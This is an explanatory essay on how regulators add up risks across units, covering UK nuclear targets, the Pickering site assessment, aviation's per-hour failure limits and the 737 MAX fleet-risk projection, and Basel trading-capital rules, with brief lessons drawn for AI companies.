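On July 27, ONR (2026) opened an eight-week public consultation on another revision of the principles, and it plans to publish the final version by the end of the year. The draft renames the targets "risk indicators" and the basic safety objectives "regulatory focus levels", to make clear that the lower figures are for directing inspectors' attention and are not goals for operators. The draft also raises some of these figures. For normal operation, the figure for a person off the site would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year. ONR considers the risk at that dose too low to deserve its attention, and the legal limit stays at 1 mSv.

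A change of wording may matter more for site totals. The draft merges Targets 5 and 7 into one indicator for people on and off the site, because the two are closely related and have the same figures. ONR presents this as a simplification. However, the 2014 edition says explicitly that both targets cover the sum of all facilities on a site, while the draft indicator refers only to "accidents", and the draft's chapter on risk omits the instruction to add up the facilities' quotas. Inspectors may continue to add them up, since ONR's guide on reasonable practicability says operators should consider the overall risk of a facility or site. The indicator for accidents that kill 100 or more people also still applies to the whole site. Even so, an operator could more easily argue for being judged facility by facility. ONR intends to update the framework again after a government panel reports on how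 much nuclear risk is tolerable.

### Pickering and the trouble with adding

The question of a site total arose in Canada at Pickering, a station near Toronto that then had six operating reactors. They shared a vacuum building designed to draw in steam and radioactive material from an accident at any of them. The regulator held hearings on the station's licence in 2013 and ordered its staff to review Pickering's method of probabilistic assessment (CNSC, 2014). It then began a pilot project with the operator, Ontario Power Generation, to assess a whole site.

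The work ran into a dispute over whether risks from different hazards and different reactors can be added at all, as a site total requires. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of six reactors has a 0.2 in 100,000 yearly chance of a large release from internal faults and a 0.9 in 100,000 chance of one from earthquakes. Each figure alone is below the customary limit of 1 in 100,000, but added together they come to 1.1 in 100,000, which puts each reactor over the limit.

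For the whole site, multiplying by six gives 6.6 in 100,000. But if any earthquake strong enough to cause a release at one reactor would cause it at all six, the chance of at least one release is only about

6 × 0.2 + 0.9 = 2.1 in 100,000

because the six reactors face the same earthquake. The lower figure describes a worse kind of accident, however, since nearly half of it consists of events in which all six reactors release radioactive material together.

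The main objection to adding risks across hazards is that the estimates differ in quality. Engineers have long experience of failing pumps and valves but much less of extreme earthquakes, so they often make cautious assumptions about earthquakes. The total may then reflect those assumptions more than the reactor's actual risk, and it could lead an operator to spend money on the hazard it understands least instead of the one most likely to cause harm. This problem justifies publishing the estimate for each hazard alongside the total, but it doesn't justify leaving out the total, because people near the site are exposed to every hazard at once. Also, if a rule compares each hazard separately with the full limit, an operator can make a reactor more likely to pass by dividing the hazards into narrower categories.

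*WGRISK Site-Level PSA Project* describes a later joint international project on the same problem. The project covers how to add risks, how accidents at different sources on a site affect each other, and which measures and safety goals suit a whole site. Canada leads its first phase. To work out how to add risks, the participants are comparing national practice and collecting methods that account for how uncertain the estimate for each hazard is and how well developed its assessment is.

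The choice of measure matters as much as the method of adding. If a site goal limits only how often at least one core melts, an accident like Fukushima, where three cores melted, counts the same as a single meltdown. Britain's Targets 7 and 9 partly avoid this because they measure harm to people. If three meltdowns expose the neighbours to more radiation than one would, the risk of death under Target 7 is higher, whichever reactors released the radiation. Target 9 is cruder because it counts an accident that kills 100 people the same as one that kills 10,000.

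## Airliners: a limit per flight hour and the risk of a whole fleet

Aviation regulators allow a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. British officials first got this number by dividing a larger total among an aircraft's possible failures, so it began as an allocated budget. But the limit is per flight hour, so a fleet that flies more hours can have more accidents and still meet it. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) projected about fifteen more fatal crashes across the whole fleet if nobody fixed the aircraft, and it let the planes keep flying.

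### Where one in a billion comes from

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the rule, traces the number to the 1960s, when the British Civil Aviation Authority was writing standards for Concorde. The derivation has four steps:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. The authority roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of them. It decided that these faults should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours.
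3. It assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 *catastrophic failure conditions*, meaning failures that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft.
4. It divided the total equally among them:

0.000001 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.000000001 per flight hour

Evidence supports the first step, but only to the nearest power of ten. The 10% is a rough estimate, the 100 is an assumption, and the equal division is a convention. Holding systems to their existing share of accidents, rather than to half of it, say, was also a choice.

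The authority first wanted manufacturers to show that all catastrophic failures together stayed below one in 10 million hours. It dropped this requirement as onerous and somewhat impractical, and instead gave each failure condition a fixed share of the budget. Nobody has to check the total. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended total. The FAA also accepts an estimate of up to three in a billion as "on the order of" one in a billion.

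Engineers add up the probabilities of the fault combinations that lead to one failure condition, but they don't have to add the totals for separate conditions. Splitting a broad condition into two narrow ones therefore doubles the allowance. Narrower hazard categories can help a reactor pass in a similar way.

Nobody can test a limit of one in a billion directly, because a single aircraft would have to fly about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours. Like nuclear engineers, aircraft engineers multiply the failure rates of separate parts. If one part fails once in 10,000 hours and its backup once in 100,000, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if a lightning strike or a maintenance error disables both parts once in a million hours, the true rate is 1,000 times the limit. The FAA therefore asks for separate studies of such common causes. With narrow exceptions,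 it also forbids any design in which a single failure, however unlikely, leads to a catastrophe.

The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and kept the same number in its 2024 revision. The agency explains that the number is not a goal for the accident rate and that aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

### Five accidents a year within the limit

Suppose, for illustration, that all the catastrophic failures of an aircraft type together cause one accident in 10 million hours, exactly the original total. If the fleet flies 50 million hours a year, the expected number of accidents is

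50,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 5 per year.

If the fleet doubles, the number of accidents a year rises from five to ten, although every aircraft still meets the limit. Under a ceiling of five accidents a year, the regulator would have to halve the permitted rate each time total flight hours doubled. An AI model's failures likewise grow with the number of queries it handles.

A rate is the right measure for one passenger, whose risk on a flight doesn't depend on how many other aircraft are in the air. It also gives designers a fixed target, which they need because they can't know how many aircraft the company will sell. But the fleet's total risk matters to whoever is responsible for all of the aircraft.

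The FAA's wording treats a catastrophic failure as acceptable if nobody expects it to happen during the entire operational life of all aircraft of that type. For a large fleet, this is stricter than the numerical limit per flight hour. If a fleet flies 50 million hours a year, a single failure condition exactly at that limit would cause an accident about once every 20 years, with a 78% chance of at least one in 30 years.

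The FAA's broader aim is that such a failure never happens on any airliner the rule covers. But it approves one type of airliner at a time, so each manufacturer is responsible only for its own aircraft.

### A failure under the wrong limit

The limit for a failure depends on how severe its effects would be. Manufacturers normally assess that severity during design, and the FAA or people it has authorized review the assessment.

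| Class | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

If engineers wrongly rate a catastrophic failure as major, the rules allow it to happen 10,000 times as often. The engineers also no longer have to ensure that no single fault can cause it, because that requirement applies only to failures rated catastrophic.

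Boeing made this kind of mistake with MCAS, software on the 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. One faulty sensor could trigger it. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize a false activation and correct it. But one of its test pilots had taken about ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had found the result "catastrophic."

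Boeing later changed the design of MCAS during flight tests but did not update its hazard assessment, which still described the software's earlier limits. Boeing also judged repeated false activations to be no worse than a single one. In a letter to the FAA, Senator Grassley cites the House finding that Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny from the regulator.

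Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS but late in the process delegated final approval to Boeing. The FAA's certification engineers reviewed the system in detail only after the first crash. Boeing and the FAA then both concluded that Boeing had broken no rules.

The division into 10% for systems and 90% for everything else makes this mistake easier. A false activation of MCAS was a system fault, but Boeing counted on pilots to catch it. Boeing could therefore rate the fault as less than catastrophic, which kept it out of the budget for catastrophic failures. If the pilots failed to catch it, someone could attribute the crash to pilot error, which belongs to the other 90%.

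### Fifteen crashes over the life of the fleet

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had made MCAS activate more than 20 times. On November 7 the FAA issued an emergency directive instructing pilots how to respond to such an event, without naming MCAS.

In December, FAA staff estimated the remaining risk with the agency's standard method for problems in aircraft already in service. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) gives the basic formula:

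fleet risk = expected number of occurrences × chance that an occurrence leads to an accident × severity.

Applying this to a fleet's remaining life gives the expected number of fatal accidents if nobody corrects the problem. The FAA's guideline for passenger airliners is 0.02, or a one-in-50 chance of a single fatal accident. It limits the fleet's total risk from each problem separately, so several problems that each meet the guideline can together exceed 0.02.

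The FAA projected 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths for the MAX, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The House report confirms the rounded figures and gives the main assumptions: a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, a lifetime of about 30 years, and the emergency directive in force but no repair to MCAS. The FAA also assumed that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) adds that the other 99 were assumed to react within ten seconds.

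The projected fleet risk was therefore 770 times the guideline, even with an optimistic assumption about the pilots. Because the formula multiplies its terms, the projection rises in proportion to the share of crews assumed to fail. If one crew in ten failed, it would rise to about 154 crashes.

The risk would have looked much less serious against a limit per flight hour. Assuming each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would fly 432 million hours in its lifetime and have one crash per 28 million hours. That projected rate is about 36 times the design limit for a single failure condition, but well below the FAA's in-service guideline for the risk to an individual passenger, which is one in 10 million per flight hour. That guideline would not have flagged the problem that the fleet's total revealed.

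### Why the FAA let the aircraft fly

An FAA review board considered the analysis on December 11, and the MAX stayed in service while Boeing redesigned MCAS. The FAA expected a repair by July 2019, and Boeing was aiming for April. Stephen Dickson, who later became head of the FAA, testified that the agency had believed its emergency directive was enough, according to AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019).

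The projection of fifteen crashes assumed that 4,800 aircraft, most of them not yet built, would fly for 30 years without being repaired. That is roughly one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years, over a total of 144,000. By March 2019, 387 aircraft were in service. If that many had flown for the seven months from December to July, the same rate would give a 2.4% chance of a crash, or 4.6 expected deaths at about 190 deaths per crash. The FAA's guideline for the period of a repair is three, so by this measure the risk was slightly too high, not hundreds of times too high.

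The FAA's method also doesn't require grounding an aircraft when the fleet total is large. The National Academies explain that the guidelines help staff decide whether to require a correction and how soon. There is no threshold for grounding an aircraft, which only the head of the FAA can do, and the National Academies think there shouldn't be one. The closest guideline is that an airliner should never carry passengers if an individual's risk of death exceeds one in 100,000 per flight hour. That limit is a rate, about 280 times the one projected for the MAX, so a fleet total of 15, or even 150, would not have reached it.

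There are good reasons to leave such a decision to a person, since the estimates are rough and a fixed threshold would give staff an incentive to adjust them. But the person who decides has to know the estimate. The House investigators could not establish which senior officials had known of the projection. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told them he was not familiar with the details of the analysis. He defended relying on pilots until the redesign was ready, saying they are "part of the system."

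Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes. Each one increased the fleet's total risk but left the risk per flight unchanged, so a limit on that rate gave nobody a reason to stop deliveries.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing all 157 people on board. The December figures implied about a 1% chance of another crash by that date. The estimate was probably much too low, though the FAA could have been very unlucky.

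The National Academies could not check the MAX analysis because FAA management declined to discuss it with them. They considered the method's definitions of risk reasonable but found serious gaps in how staff estimate the inputs. The method had no proper way to assess how reliably crews respond or how often software fails. It also had no guidance on uncertainty, so staff compared a single number with the guideline. The handbook dated from 2011, and the FAA had one recognized expert on the method.

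### Three days after the second crash

Engineers in the FAA's Seattle office now recommended grounding the MAX because the two crashes looked alike. On March 12, one of the engineers drafted a new estimate that put the fleet risk at over 13 times the guideline, Shepardson reported for Reuters. According to MarketBeat's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023), an FAA official said the estimate suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days.

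The factor of 13 probably refers to a different guideline from December's factor of 770, so the smaller number doesn't mean a lower risk. Thirteen times the repair-period guideline of three deaths is 39, roughly the expected deaths from a one-in-five chance of losing a full aircraft. The December figures imply a chance of about 0.7% over the same 60 days. One more crash had raised the estimated short-term risk more than thirtyfold, although the aircraft and its software were the same.

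FAA officials still waited for better data on the crashes before grounding the aircraft on March 13. Accounts differ on whether they overruled their engineers. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* presents the delay as time spent getting and interpreting more detailed data. The government's inspector general later recommended that the FAA document how it makes such decisions and review its numerical guidelines. The FAA agreed, according to HSToday.

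### Boeing's rule for combining a rate and a total

Boeing had an internal rule that used both measures. A fault was a safety issue if it made a catastrophe more likely than one in a billion per flight, unless the chance of a catastrophe over the fleet's remaining life was below 10%. A fault that made a catastrophe more likely than one in 10 million per flight was a safety issue however few flights remained. A hearing record from the U.S. House of Representatives shows that a company safety board applied the rule to the MAX after the Lion Air crash, found a risk above one in a billion per flight, and classed the problem as a safety issue.

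Suppose an old aircraft type has 500,000 flights left and a fault that would cause a crash once in 20 million flights. That rate is 50 times the first limit, but the chance of a crash before the fleet retires is only 2.5%, so the fault passes this test. The exception avoids expensive repairs to aircraft that will soon stop flying, and the second limit caps the risk to passengers who still fly on them.

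The test can accept a high risk per flight if the fleet's total risk is small, but it doesn't reject an acceptable risk per flight when the total is large. A fault with exactly a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a crash on each flight passes even if the fleet has 400 million flights ahead of it, although the chance of a crash over those flights is about 33%.

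## Bank trading rules: capital for each desk and for the whole bank

Supervisors decide separately for each trading desk whether a bank may use its own risk model, but they set a capital requirement for the bank as a whole. The international rules also limit how much a bank can lower this requirement by assuming that its losses in different markets won't coincide. A bank that uses its own model gets credit for half of the diversification the model estimates between broad kinds of market risk.

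### Capital as a buffer

*Capital* is the part of a bank's funding that it doesn't have to repay, mostly money from shareholders. A bank with assets worth 1,000 might owe 920 to depositors and other lenders and have 80 of capital. If the assets lose 50, the shareholders bear the whole loss and the bank can still repay everyone else. If they lose 100, the bank owes more than it owns. A capital requirement limits risk indirectly, by making a bank have more capital if it wants to take more risk. A bank that can't raise more has to take less risk.

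A *trading desk* is a group of traders who follow one strategy in related products, such as government bonds or shares in small companies. A bank with two desks that could each lose 100 in a bad fortnight needs 200 of capital if their bad fortnights always coincide, less if they seldom do, and hardly any if one desk reliably gains when the other loses. The bank has a reason to prefer a low estimate of the capital it needs, because shareholders earn a higher return when the same business needs less of their money. But if the estimate is too low, depositors and taxpayers may have to pay for part of the loss, so supervisors don't leave the estimate entirely to the bank.

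### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks commonly measure trading risk in one of two ways. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which publishes the international standards, defines *value at risk* as the worst loss to expect from market movements over a given period at a chosen level of confidence. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $10 million at the 95% level, it expects to lose more than that on only one day in 20. The loss on such a day could be $11 million or $1 billion, and the value at risk would be the same. *Expected shortfall* is the average loss in the cases beyond value at risk, which at the 95% level are the worst 5%.

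Value at risk can be zero for each unit and large for the total. Take a loan with a 4% chance of losing 100 over a year. A 95% value at risk disregards the worst 5% of outcomes, and every outcome in which the borrower defaults is among them, so the value at risk is zero. The same is true of a second, independent loan with the same odds. But the chance that the bank loses money on at least one of them is

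1 − 0.96² = 0.0784

or 7.84%. That is more than 5%, so the value at risk of the pair is 100. A bank that capped value at risk at 50 would approve each loan with room to spare, and the pair would be at twice the cap. With 100 such loans, all with a value at risk of zero, the bank would be about 98% sure to lose money on at least one.

Expected shortfall counts the small chance of default from the start. For one loan, the worst 5% of outcomes consists of the 4% in which the borrower defaults and another 1% in which nothing happens, so the average loss is 80. For the independent pair, both borrowers default in 0.16% of outcomes, and a single default fills the other 4.84%:

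(0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) ÷ 0.05 = 103.2.

| What the bank holds | Chance of any loss | 95% value at risk | 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loan | 4% | 0 | 80 |
| Two independent loans | 7.84% | 100 | 103.2 |
| Two loans that always default together | 4% | 0 | 160 |

Value at risk makes the last pair look harmless, although it has a 4% chance of losing 200 and the independent pair has only a 0.16% chance. Expected shortfall ranks the last pair as riskier. The expected shortfall of a total never exceeds the sum of the parts' expected shortfalls, which here is 160, however the losses are linked. A bank can therefore divide a ceiling on expected shortfall among its units and be sure that the total stays within it, which value at risk doesn't guarantee. A company can divide a ceiling on its overall chance of failure among its projects in the same way, because the overall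 chance never exceeds the sum of the projects' chances.

### Permission for each desk

The Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, uses expected shortfall for most trading risk. Its *Internal models approach* requires banks to calculate this measure every day at the 97.5% level, for the whole bank and for each desk with permission to use a model. The result is almost the same as the older measure, value at risk at 99%, if losses follow a bell curve, and usually higher if extreme losses are more common than a bell curve implies.

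The calculation starts from losses over ten days and scales them up for positions that are hard to sell. The rules assume a bank needs ten days to sell shares in a large company, 60 days to sell a risky company's bonds, and 120 days to sell some complex products. The 120-day assumption raises the figure to about three and a half times the ten-day loss.

Every quarter, each desk's model has to pass two tests. The first, *backtesting*, compares the desk's actual results with the losses the model predicted. The second checks whether the model explains the desk's daily profits and losses closely enough, and sorts desks into green, amber and red zones. A desk in the amber zone can keep using its model, but the bank has to hold extra capital. A desk that fails either test has to switch to the *standardised approach*, in which regulators supply the risk weights and correlations.

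This power over single desks was one of the main changes in the Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016). It stops a bank from using good results on other desks to hide a badly modelled one, and it lets supervisors trust some of a bank's models without trusting all of them.

When a desk fails, the bank's capital requirement can rise by more than the desk's own charge. The bank calculates one requirement for desks with models and another for desks without them, then adds the two, with no credit for offsets between the groups. If a currency desk protects the bank against losses on a bond desk and then loses permission to use its model, the bank needs capital for both sides of the hedge, even though its positions haven't changed.

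### Half the bank's figure and half the sum

For the desks that keep their models, the bank calculates the main charge in four steps:

1. It puts all their positions into one model and calculates expected shortfall for the bank, using its own estimates of how markets move together.
2. It repeats the calculation for each of five risk classes, holding everything else constant. The classes are interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and *credit spreads*, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay.
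3. It adds up the risk-class figures.
4. It averages that sum with the bank-wide figure from the first step.

If a bank has stand-alone figures of 100 for interest rates, 80 for shares and 60 for currencies, they sum to 240. Its model puts the diversified total at 150. The charge is

0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 240 = 195.

Diversification lowers the model's total by 90, but the bank may count only 45 of that reduction. The bank gets only half credit even for a perfect hedge, so if two classes have figures of 100 each and cancel out completely in the model, it still needs 100.

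The sum has one figure for each risk class, but permission is given to each desk separately. A desk that trades the bonds of Brazilian companies is exposed to interest rates, currencies and credit spreads, so its positions enter three of the five figures. A bank with 50 such desks has 50 permissions, five stand-alone figures and one total. Grouping by risk class makes sense because a fall in share prices can hit many desks at once. Permission is better given desk by desk because each desk has its own traders, results and model errors.

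The charge also includes an allowance for errors in the model. The bank multiplies its average over the last 60 days by at least 1.5, so an average of 195 becomes 292.5. If losses exceed the bank's predictions too often, the factor rises to as much as 2. The supervisor can set it higher.

When a bank has too few real prices to model a risk, it has to estimate the loss from that risk in a severe scenario. If the supervisor rejects the scenario, the bank has to assume the maximum possible loss. For most of these risks, the rules also fix how the losses combine, so the bank can't lower the total by arguing that the risks are unrelated. Two losses of 100 count as 165, compared with 141 if they were treated as independent and 200 if they were simply added.

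### Why regulators settled on a compromise

The 2016 standard aimed to limit "the capital-reducing effects of hedging and diversification", according to the summary quoted in FindKnowDo's *Basel Committee Tightens Capital Requirements for Market Risk*. The Basel Committee explained in a later note that the reform drew on what had gone wrong before the financial crisis.

Each half of the formula corrects a fault in the other. If regulators used only the bank-wide figure, the requirement would depend on the bank's estimates of how different markets move together. Those estimates are hard to make, can be least reliable in a crisis, and save the bank money if they are low. If regulators used only the sum, a bank that spread its risks well would need as much capital as one whose losses all came at once. The bank would also have little reason to hedge a risk with a position in another risk class,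 because that position would add to the charge.

The rules simply set the weight at one half, without deriving it. How much protection this gives depends on *correlation*, which measures how closely two results move together: 0 means they show no tendency to do so, and 1 means they move in perfect step. Assume, as a simplification, that the three figures combine like standard deviations and that every pair has the same correlation *r*. Then

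total² = 100² + 80² + 60² + 2*r*(100 × 80 + 100 × 60 + 80 × 60).

The model's total of 150 implies a correlation of about 0.07. The charge of 195, before any multiplier, would still cover the total if the correlation rose to about 0.48, but not if it rose to 0.8, which would bring the total to 224. The half therefore covers a large error in the correlations, but not the largest errors.

Because the limit is so simple, a bank with excellent evidence for its correlations loses the same share of the benefit as a bank that guessed. The limit also applies only between classes. Within a class, banks may use their own estimates, so a bank that trades only shares gets full credit for spreading its money across countries, even if stock markets around the world fall together.

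### What happened to correlations in the crisis

In 2008 US shares lost more than a third of their value, high-yield corporate bonds about a quarter and a leading commodity index nearly half, though the three belong to different Basel risk classes. Many investors had bought commodities because their prices had usually moved independently of shares, and they lost money on both. This was partly because investors who had lost money on mortgages or had to repay loans sold whatever they could, and the same forced selling pushed down prices across markets unrelated to housing.

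Joint losses over one year are weaker evidence that risk classes move together than daily correlations are, and some holdings still offset losses elsewhere. US government bonds gained in 2008, so adding up the risk classes would have overstated the total loss of a bank that held them. After the crisis, regulators therefore had reason to rely less on diversification, but not to disregard it.

Basel's main response was to base the calculation on a crisis. A bank has to find the 12 months, searching back to at least 2007, in which its present portfolio would have lost the most. It assesses all the important prices jointly, so the result includes the correlations of that year as well as the size of the price moves. Many of today's products have no prices from 2007, so the bank can use a smaller set of prices with a long history and scale up the result. For example, its expected shortfall under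 current conditions might be 100 with all prices and 80 with the smaller set. If the smaller set gives 120 in the crisis year, the bank uses

120 × 100 ÷ 80 = 150.

In the earlier example, 150 could already be a crisis figure, so the half-and-half formula adds a second layer of protection in case the next crisis has different correlations from the last one. For example, a bank that prepared for another 2008 would have expected government bonds to gain when shares fell, but in 2022 US shares and government bonds each lost more than a tenth of their value.

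### Dividing the total among desks

The head of a desk can't work out from a bank-wide figure of 150 how much risk the desk may take. *Euler allocation* is one way to divide the total into budgets. Each desk's share is its size multiplied by the rate at which the total rises when the desk grows slightly. For risk measures that double when every position doubles, such as standard deviation and expected shortfall, these shares always sum to the total.

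Two desks have results with standard deviations of 30 and 40, which measure how widely the results vary. If the results are uncorrelated, the total is

√(30² + 40²) = 50.

The first desk's share is 30² ÷ 50 = 18 and the second's is 40² ÷ 50 = 32, and together they make 50. If the first desk grows by 1%, the total rises by about 0.18, which is 1% of that desk's share.

A bank could instead measure how much the total would fall if it closed each desk. Without the first desk the total would be 40, so that desk seems to add 10. Without the second it would be 30, so that desk seems to add 20. These figures sum to 30, which leaves 20 of the total of 50 assigned to neither desk. The marginal risks of competing AI developers can sum to less than the total risk for the same reason. Euler allocation avoids this gap by considering a small change in each desk's size rather than its removal.

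| Correlation between the desks | Total | First desk's share | Second desk's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 18 | −10 | 28 |
| 0 | 50 | 18 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 61 | 25 | 36 |
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 40 |

With perfect correlation, there is no diversification benefit, and each desk's share equals its stand-alone risk. When the desks largely hedge each other, the first desk's share is negative because expanding it slightly would reduce the bank's risk.

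When a bank uses expected shortfall, a unit's share is its average loss in the cases where the whole bank loses more than its value at risk, as *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for capital allocation under copula-dependent risk models* (2014) explains. For example, a bank might simulate 1,000 days and lose an average of $80 million on the worst 25. If on those 25 days the bond desk lost an average of $60 million, the share desk lost $30 million and the currency desk gained $10 million, their shares are $60 million, $30 million and −$10 million. Any heavy losses the currency desk had on other days don't affect its share.

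The method also works for Basel's half-and-half charge. *Capital allocation under the Fundamental Review of Trading Book* (2018) proves that the desks' shares still add up to the full charge, but warns that a share can be negative when desks hedge each other.

Tasche's *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (2007) collects the arguments for the method. Practitioners like it because the shares add up to the total without adjustment. Denault derived it from game theory, and Kalkbrener showed that, under some technical conditions, it is the only method compatible with the diversification rule that no unit's share should exceed its stand-alone risk. Gründl and Schmeiser, however, concluded that insurance companies don't need to allocate capital at all.

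Managers may find the shares hard to accept because each desk's share depends on what all the other desks do. In the table, the first desk's share rises from 18 to 30 when the correlation goes from 0 to 1, although its own results vary no more than before. If its budget was 20, it is now over budget without making any new trades. A stand-alone limit of 30 would have been predictable, but the bank's total would have grown from 50 to 70 without any desk breaching its limit.

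The shares also depend on who chooses the correlation. If both desks bet on rising prices, assuming no correlation instead of a perfect one reduces the total from 70 to 50. If they bet in opposite directions on prices that move together, assuming a perfect correlation reduces it from 50 to 10. A bank that could pick the assumption for each portfolio would therefore pick a low correlation for one-sided bets and a high one for hedged bets. The Basel Committee's rules on losses from defaults ban this practice and require banks to base the correlations on at least ten years of data. Banks can also be tempted to change other parts of their models. In 2012, JPMorgan breached a bank-wide limit and then adopted a new model that produced a lower figure.

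### Where the rules apply in late 2026

Basel standards have no legal force until governments adopt them, and the largest Western markets have been slow to adopt the trading rules. The rules were due to apply in full in the European Union from January 2027. In June the European Commission decided to delay them for three years to see what the US and Britain would do, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026). EU governments and the European Parliament had until early December to veto the interim regime, which is to run from 2027 to the end of 2029. The Commission argued that European banks had to compete on equal terms, much as AI developers cite their rivals when they reserve the right to relax their safeguards.

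US regulators proposed their version in March. It would apply to the largest banks and to any other bank whose trading assets and liabilities are at least $5 billion or 10% of its total assets. The standardised approach would be the default, but banks could use models for desks that qualify, according to PwC's *Our Take* (2026). Failing the test on daily profits and losses would have no regulatory consequences for the first three years. Schroeder reports in *Bowman* (2026) that the Federal Reserve's head of supervision told Congress on December 1 that she expected a final vote that month.

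On its own, the American proposal would raise capital requirements for trading risk. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026) notes that regulators expect changes to their yearly stress tests to largely offset the increase in market-risk and operational-risk requirements. The stress tests already covered some of the same risks, so a bank could have to hold capital twice for the same possible loss. An organization that adds up risks from several reviews can also count the same risk twice.

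The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has also chosen to give permission desk by desk. In 2025 it planned to start most of the new rules in January 2027 and the part on internal models a year later.

Some banks elsewhere already work under the new rules without using models. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS both chose the standardised approach. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that temporary relief in Europe has done little to encourage the use of models. A bank that uses models has to maintain data and pass tests for every desk, and it can lose permission in any quarter, so a higher but more predictable charge may be cheaper. If many banks decide this way, the half-and-half formula, however sensible, will cover few desks.

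Diversification is also disputed under the standardised approach, which simply adds up the risk classes. *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that European dealers now want a correlation parameter that would give them credit for diversification across asset classes.

### What AI companies could borrow

As with the two loans, an AI company can approve every project and miss their combined risk if its rule treats any risk below some cut-off as zero. Capability thresholds have this weakness, so a company that wants to know its total risk has to record estimates for the small risks too.

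AI companies could also approve risks project by project and add them up by shared component, much as banks approve risks by desk and add them up by risk class. A company with 200 projects could review each one separately, then group their risks by the model, filter or instructions they share. It might lower its total risk estimate somewhat for using several vendors, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so full credit for diversification would be hard to defend.

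Outsiders could set that credit, at least where a company has little data. Under a fixed rule for combining risks, the company couldn't get below its ceiling by assuming a more favorable correlation between failures. It would still have to estimate each project's own risk, and banks have much better data for that.

A trading desk gets new prices and a new profit or loss every day. If its 99% value at risk is correct, its losses should exceed that figure on two or three of about 250 trading days a year, so a bad model is soon detected. The AI failures that matter most are far rarer. Banks have the same problem when they model defaults, because the rules require them to estimate a loss expected only once in 1,000 years. The Basel Committee acknowledges that backtesting can't directly validate such a model, and tells banks to rely more on stress tests and other indirect checks. Banks at least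 have years of records on borrowers who defaulted, while AI developers have only a short history of incidents, mostly involving models they have already replaced.

A larger difference is that capital can cover any kind of trading loss, but not every harm from AI. If a desk loses 100, then 100 of capital covers it, whichever desk it was and whatever went wrong. AI companies and their insurers could cover some harms, such as stolen funds or a customer's lost business, but they can't use a reserve to reverse a death or recall a weapon design that has spread. A bank that exceeds its limit can raise more capital and keep its positions, but an AI developer that exceeds a ceiling on deaths would have to reduce the risk.

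Using Euler allocation for AI, as some researchers have proposed, would require deciding what a negative share means. On a trading floor, one desk's gain pays for another's loss. But a medical chatbot that saves lives doesn't undo the deaths that another product causes, so its benefits shouldn't give the company room for a more dangerous project. A monitoring system that stops other projects from failing does prevent harm, so it could reasonably get a negative share, provided that its own failure wouldn't disable every project's protection at once.

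## JPMorgan in 2012: a bank-wide limit and a changed measure

In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase exceeded its bank-wide limit on trading risk, mainly because one unit had grown fast. Top managers temporarily raised the limit, and within days the bank adopted a new model that halved the unit's reported risk. The unit kept growing, and by the end of the year it had lost $6.2 billion.

### A hedge that kept growing

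The unit was the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. It also traded credit derivatives, which work much like insurance on debt. One side pays a regular fee, and the other pays out if a borrower defaults. At first the CIO mostly bought this protection, so that it would gain in a credit crisis when the rest of the bank was losing money.

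The portfolio covered a net $4 billion of debt at the start of 2011, $51 billion at the end of that year and $157 billion by the end of March 2012, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). Much of the growth in 2012 came from an attempt to make the portfolio safer. Senior managers had told the CIO to reduce its *risk-weighted assets*, the figure from which regulators calculate required capital. The traders estimated that closing enough positions would cost around $500 million. Instead of closing them, they sold large amounts of protection to balance the protection they had already bought.

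The new positions covered different groups of companies and different periods from the old ones, so the two offset each other poorly and the portfolio could lose money on both. It also became very hard to sell. By April the CIO's position in one credit index alone was $82.2 billion, equal to 10 to 15 days of the whole market's trading in that index. The bank would have needed 50 to 75 trading days to get out if it had limited itself to a fifth of each day's trading to avoid moving the price.

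### Limits for the unit and for the bank

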